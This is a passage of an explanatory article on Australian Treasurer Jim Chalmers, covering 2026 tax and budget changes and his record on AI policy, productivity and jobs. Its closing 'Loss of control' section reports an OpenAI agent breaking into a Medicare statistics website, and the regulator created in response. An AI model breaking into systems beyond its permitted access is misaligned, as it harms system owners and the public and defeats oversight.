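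That is a good argument for indexation in general, but indexation works badly for start-ups. Founders often have almost no purchase price to adjust for inflation, so nearly the whole gain is taxable. The government has in effect acknowledged this by proposing a separate concession for innovative businesses. The Senate sent the bill for that concession to an inquiry due to report on 18 March 2027 (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Startup CGT carve-out sent to inquiry as trust tax passes*).

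The Senate passed the trust tax in late November 2026, again with the Greens' support, and *Government is 'alienating' SMEs with trust tax laws* (Santhebennur, 2026) confirms that it is now law. Accountants object mostly to how the government handled it. The Tax Institute, a professional body, says it supports the aim of a fairer system, but that around 350,000 small businesses operate through these trusts and "the rules are not finished" (Dynamic Business, *Small businesses get a new trust tax*). CPA Australia, an accounting body, complained that the government had not released even a draft of any of the 12 sets of detailed rules that ministers can make under the law.

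CPA Australia (2026) had also challenged the government's figures on the June law, estimating that compliance would cost $295 million to $542 million a year, compared with Treasury's estimate of $88.4 million. Accountants have some interest in the question because they would receive much of that money, but they also know better than most people how long the paperwork takes.

### December 2026

The economy has weakened since the budget. Unemployment rose to 4.9 per cent in October, a five-year high, and growth slowed in the September quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to see reduced government revenue as economy slows* (2026). Inflation stayed high, partly because a war in Iran had pushed up energy prices, and in November the Reserve Bank raised interest rates to their highest level in 18 years.

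The Queenslander's *‘No point waiting’* (2026) reported on 6 December that house prices had fallen at the steepest rate in 40 years. The fall coincided with the tax changes, but it also followed five interest rate rises, and Chalmers says the market had been soft for most of the year, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The tax changes may well have had some effect already, though they don't start until July 2027, because anyone who has bought an established house since budget night knows that the deductions will end. Higher interest rates also reduce how much every buyer can borrow. Comparing established homes with new ones would help separate the two effects, since interest rates affect both but the new limit on negative gearing applies only to established homes.

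Chalmers says people should judge the reforms over years and decades, and that the worse economy makes them "even more important now". This is a reasonable argument about housing but a less convincing one about the budget, because Albanese and colleagues said in May that the new revenue would go back to workers and businesses in the near term and help the budget only later.

On 2 December, Chalmers said the government now expected $14 billion less revenue over four years than it had in May. Stronger superannuation tax receipts will add $8 billion this year, but rising unemployment and slower growth will take $22 billion from the next three. This is the first time the government has lowered its revenue forecast since Labor took office. Before Chalmers gave these figures, Deloitte had projected that the budget would be $40 billion worse off by 2029–30, with $24.6 billion of that coming from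 higher spending.

His critics say he should have cut spending earlier. Matt Canavan, the leader of the Nationals, said that the government "did exactly the wrong thing" as inflation built up. Smith made the narrower claim that government spending was adding to inflation, though it was not the only cause, while the Reserve Bank was trying to bring inflation down. That claim is compatible with Chalmers's own explanation, which blamed inflation mainly on the conflict in the Middle East.

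Chalmers has promised "a modest net saving" in the mid-year update, with some measures worth more than $1 billion each and no severe cuts to services. The Australian newspaper reported that the government might also push billions of dollars of infrastructure spending beyond the four-year forecast period. That would ease pressure on a crowded construction industry, but it would only postpone the cost. The update is due on Friday 11 December, a few days after the Reserve Bank's last interest rate decision of the year.

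## What has he said and done about artificial intelligence?

Chalmers was writing about artificial intelligence (AI) five years before he became Treasurer. In office he has treated it mainly as a way to raise productivity and has left most of the rule-making to other ministers.

### *Changing Jobs*

In September 2017, while shadow finance minister, Chalmers published *Changing Jobs: The Fair Go in the Machine Age* with Mike Quigley, an engineer who had led the early construction of Australia's National Broadband Network. They expected machines to take over many routine jobs, both manual and mental, and asked who would lose from this and what governments, schools and workers should do about it.

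The automation forecasts available to Chalmers and Quigley varied widely. The lowest put 9 per cent of jobs across the OECD countries at risk. Another predicted that 35 per cent of British jobs would disappear within two decades. An Australian study estimated that 40 per cent of the country's jobs had a more than 70 per cent chance of being automated within 15 years. Much of the gap arises because the high estimates treat each occupation as a single unit, while the low one looks at the tasks within a job, and most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate. Saliba's (2017) review places Chalmers and Quigley's book, *Changing Jobs*, somewhere in the middle and finds its 33 recommendations sensible and "none too radical".

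Most of their remedies involved education. Australians would need more science, technology and, above all, mathematics, and everyone would have to become a "computational thinker", which roughly means learning to approach problems algorithmically. Government would maintain a safety net and help people retrain.

According to Wikipedia's article on Chalmers, he has spoken well of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He may have done so elsewhere, but he opposed the idea in his 2017 book with Quigley. They wrote that "welfare without work doesn't guarantee happiness", because a job also gives people teamwork and a sense of contributing something. They objected to paying a chief executive the same as a struggling single mother, and cited Andrew Leigh's argument that replacing the existing welfare system with a basic income would increase inequality.

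One reviewer recommended the book but complained that it did not plan for the worst case. The reviewer estimated that a tenth of the workforce already lacked enough paid work to live on, and that automation might remove another 35 per cent of jobs. If new kinds of work absorbed only 20 per cent, a quarter of the workforce would have no real job within 20 years.

The arithmetic is rough, since it probably counts some people twice and employers don't always automate a job just because they can. Nine years later, official unemployment is far below that level. But the underlying complaint still has some merit, because retraining only helps if there are enough jobs to retrain for, and the book offered little if there weren't.

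### The middle path

Chalmers returned to the book in August 2025, in an article for The Guardian. According to The Indian Sun's *Chalmers on AI opportunity not threat* (2025), he called AI the defining economic challenge of the decade and described the pace of change since 2017 as "breathtaking". He cited two Australian companies as examples. The value of Canva, a design software company, had risen from US$1 billion to more than US$30 billion, and AirTrunk, a data centre operator, had grown from two sites to more than a dozen.

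He called his position the middle path. On 6 August, in Treasury's *Press conference, Canberra* (2025), he described three schools of thought: the "let it rip crowd", the people who pull the doona (quilt) over their heads, and the government, which saw the economic benefits but put workers first. A week later, in Treasury's *Interview with Michelle Grattan, Politics podcast, The Conversation* (2025), he said the aim was to regulate as much as necessary to protect people, and as little as possible beyond that to encourage innovation and growth.

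Hardly anyone would disagree with this, so it is a poor guide to particular decisions. Few people in the Australian debate wanted no rules at all or thought they could stop the technology. The main argument was between people who all wanted some regulation but disagreed about how much was necessary.

The Productivity Commission preferred to rely on existing laws, after a review to find any gaps in them. Its draft report, released the night before the press conference, estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over ten years. Rintoul, in *AI is a ‘Game-Changer’*, describes that figure as conservative. It is about 4 per cent of one year's GDP, a worthwhile gain but a modest one for something Chalmers was calling a game changer. He said the commission's broad directions were largely consistent with his own, but he would not commit to the review.

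Ed Husic, who was industry minister until he moved to the backbench in 2025, wanted one overarching law on AI. Chalmers said he respected both views and declined to choose. He was just as careful with the Australian Council of Trade Unions, which wanted "AI implementation agreements" to protect workers when employers introduce the technology. When a reporter asked whether the middle path included these agreements, he said he listened to the unions as he did to the Tech Council, the industry's lobby group.

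He did take a position on copyright, after a week. Writers and musicians feared that the government would let technology companies train AI on their work without permission or payment, an idea raised in the commission's report. On 6 August Chalmers said that existing law applied and that the government hadn't been working on changes to it. By 13 August he was telling Grattan that it had no interest in "weakening or watering down" copyright.

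He was more optimistic about jobs than many of the workers he was addressing. Asked whether he was comfortable with some people losing their jobs to AI in return for higher productivity, he said that technological change typically creates more opportunities than it discards, and that government had to give people the skills to adapt. He had given much the same answer in 2017.

### From no AI Act to mandatory standards

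Chalmers told Grattan that an AI Act was mainly a matter for Tim Ayres, Husic's successor as industry minister, and that he did not want to interfere with Ayres's work. Copyright was the responsibility of the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland. Chalmers himself dealt mostly with investment. On the day of the press conference, he also discussed AI infrastructure, among other things, with institutional investors who together managed around $3 trillion.

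At the end of November 2025, the government decided against a separate AI law, as The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) reported. In December, Ayres released a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and created an AI Safety Institute. Grattan, in Open Forum's *Risks and opportunities* (2026), writes that people saw the plan as light-touch regulation and as reflecting Chalmers's position. That suggests Chalmers had some influence over a decision that was formally Ayres's, but Grattan is describing how people interpreted the plan, not what happened in cabinet.

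The policy lasted about seven months. On 15 July 2026, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with a bill to follow early in 2027. Large new data centres would have to pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the electricity grid, put at least as much energy into it as they take out, and limit their water use. The government had published similar but voluntary expectations in March. Albanese also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work, and gave Chalmers responsibility for AI's part in the productivity agenda.

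Kimberlee Weatherall, a University of Sydney professor who works on AI governance, was not surprised by the policy change, saying that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot" in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* (2026). Until then, Australia had relied on general laws and voluntary guidelines, the first from 2019, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

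The plan soon grew beyond electricity and water. The Office of AI's consultation in September and October covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and companies that train large AI models in Australia. These companies would have to meet binding safety and security requirements and report certain incidents to the government, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

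Labor has not revived the AI Act it considered and dropped in 2025, which would have resembled the European Union's law. Albanese said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because that could drive investment away. But Husic had argued that existing laws were not enough, and the government now agrees with him about data centres and the training of large models. Chalmers did not have to retract anything, because his phrase "as much as we need to" fits both the old policy and the new one.

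The government also ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let AI developers copy Australian works for training without permission. Albanese said that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news in this way unless the artist controls the use and the price, and that "anything less, is theft". He did not explain how artists would set that price.

### The Treasury advice of September 2026

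Chalmers made his fullest economic case for AI in *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution*, an opinion piece published in The Australian Financial Review on 1 September 2026. He called AI "the biggest economic transformation in our lifetime" and compared it with the British textile industry between 1760 and 1800, when a worker went from spinning one thread at a time to operating a machine that spun 400. He did not mention that the same machines wiped out hand spinning, which had been a major source of paid work for women.

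His stronger argument was that AI could raise productivity in services, including the care of an ageing population, whereas earlier technologies mostly raised it in goods that countries trade with each other. He also pointed to about $150 billion of planned investment in data centres by 2030, around 5 per cent of GDP. He wrote that to get the benefits, Australia would have to train some models at home and help more firms adopt AI, especially small and medium ones.

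The article drew on new Treasury advice, which was more cautious. Treasury assumes that productivity will grow by 1.2 per cent a year in the long run. AI would supply "some, but not all" of that growth, according to the passages that Grattan quotes in Switzer's *Can AI fix Australia’s productivity flatline?*, although some news reports attributed all of it to AI. Labour productivity has been mostly flat for a decade and fell in 2024–25, so even 1.2 per cent growth would be a large improvement.

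Treasury also gave a better and a worse case. The differences look small from year to year but become very large over the four decades that its long-term projections cover:

| Treasury's case | Productivity growth per year | Output per hour after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances and spreads slowly | 0.5–0.8% | 22–38% higher |
| Long-run assumption | 1.2% | 61% higher |
| AI advances and spreads fast | 1.5–2% | 81–121% higher |

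The worse case is roughly Australia's current underlying rate, so the official forecast already depends on AI or something else raising that rate above its recent level.

How far that happens depends largely on what firms do. About two-thirds of Australian businesses say they use AI in some form, but fewer than one in ten call their use significant. Treasury expects large firms to adopt AI faster than small ones because they have more data and skilled staff and can better afford the computing. It warned that this could produce a two-speed economy and advised that AI is no substitute for structural reform, Information Age reported. Firms would also have to change how they organise and manage work, which is slow and expensive. In Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* (2026), Andrew McKellar of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry blamed regulation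 and taxes for holding business back.

Chalmers told an ABC podcast in July that AI would raise productivity and, in turn, bring interest rates down, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie Treasurer outlines government goals with AI* (2026). Treasury, however, advised that the large AI companies increasingly borrow to pay for their investment, which adds to demand for the world's savings and could push up the neutral interest rate, the level at which rates neither stimulate the economy nor slow it. It expected less of this pressure if the productivity gains turned out smaller than hoped. AI could still lower rates for a time, because higher productivity can reduce inflation and let a central bank cut them, but cheaper mortgages are not certain.

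### AI in the Intergenerational Report

Three weeks after the article, Chalmers released Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), which projects the economy and the budget to 2066. Its 30-page first chapter is about AI, ahead of geopolitics, energy and ageing. Treasury projects that income per person will be 55 per cent higher by 2065–66. Even with that growth, it expects the budget to remain in deficit, by 0.3 per cent of GDP in 2036–37 and 1.8 per cent in 2065–66.

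In the 2023 Intergenerational Report, Treasury expected AI and robotics to barely affect productivity over 40 years, according to Information Age's *Tech alone won't boost Australia's productivity*. It now describes AI as the first credible accelerant of global productivity growth in almost two decades, but has kept its assumption of 1.2 per cent productivity growth. Australia's recent record did not support that figure, and AI has given Treasury a better reason to believe it.

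In *2065*, a commentary on the report, the finance commentator Peter Switzer (2026) wrote that some economists think the number is still too high. He also argued that the productivity growth Chalmers is counting on for the budget may come at the expense of the workers Chalmers says he represents. Chalmers told an audience at the Australian National University that AI's effects on productivity, investment and the labour market "will be dramatic".

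### The effect on jobs so far

The best Australian evidence on AI's effect on jobs comes from a study the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published in early July 2026. It found no sign of broad upheaval in the labour market. Young people's position had mostly not worsened, and workers were not changing occupations any faster than before.

The department also compared occupations by how exposed they are to automation by generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. A statistical model gave a similar result, with employment in occupations well above average in exposure (by one standard deviation) about 2 per cent below its earlier trend.

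For Chalmers this is mostly reassuring. Jobs in the exposed occupations were still increasing, and a 2 per cent shortfall over more than three years is small. AI may not be the whole cause, since the period also included rising interest rates and rapid hiring in care work, which is hard to automate. The findings fit his claim that technology usually creates more work than it destroys, but they can't confirm it, because the data stop in February 2026, when fewer than one firm in ten made significant use of AI, and Treasury expects the effects to accelerate. When Albanese described the study a week later, he mentioned strong graduate employment and growth in technology jobs but left out the slower growth in exposed occupations.

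Treasury's advice raises a harder problem for *Changing Jobs*. In 2017 Chalmers and Quigley were worried about routine work and wanted Australians to move into jobs that needed mathematics and technical skill. Treasury now says that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could automate a significant share of the non-routine mental work that highly skilled people do. Some of the jobs that looked safe in 2017 are therefore among the more exposed, and a worker who followed the book's advice may need to retrain again. Mathematics probably still helps people check what an AI system produces, but it no longer offers the same protection. The Industry department has meanwhile stopped measuring progress towards the government's goal of 1.2 million technology workers by 2030.

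### Loss of control

In September 2026 the American company OpenAI told the government that on 18 June one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a statistics website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for companies that build the most advanced AI models and want to operate in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that these companies would have to manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The AI Safety Institute would test the models independently, and companies that refused the tests would face penalties. The government also accepted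 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that one was for agencies to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its models. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, spoke alongside Albanese.

Chalmers wrote his September article before most of this was public. He referred in it to "serious risks" and "substantial risks", but did not mention a catastrophe or the possibility that people could lose control of AI, either there or in his foreword to the Intergenerational Report. Both are short texts by a minister whose job is the economy, and they don't show that he dismisses the danger. In the article, he listed the possibility that AI may be "self-developing" among the reasons its economic impact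 could differ from that of earlier technologies. This is also one of the main reasons some researchers fear losing control, because a system that improves itself could change faster than anyone can test it.
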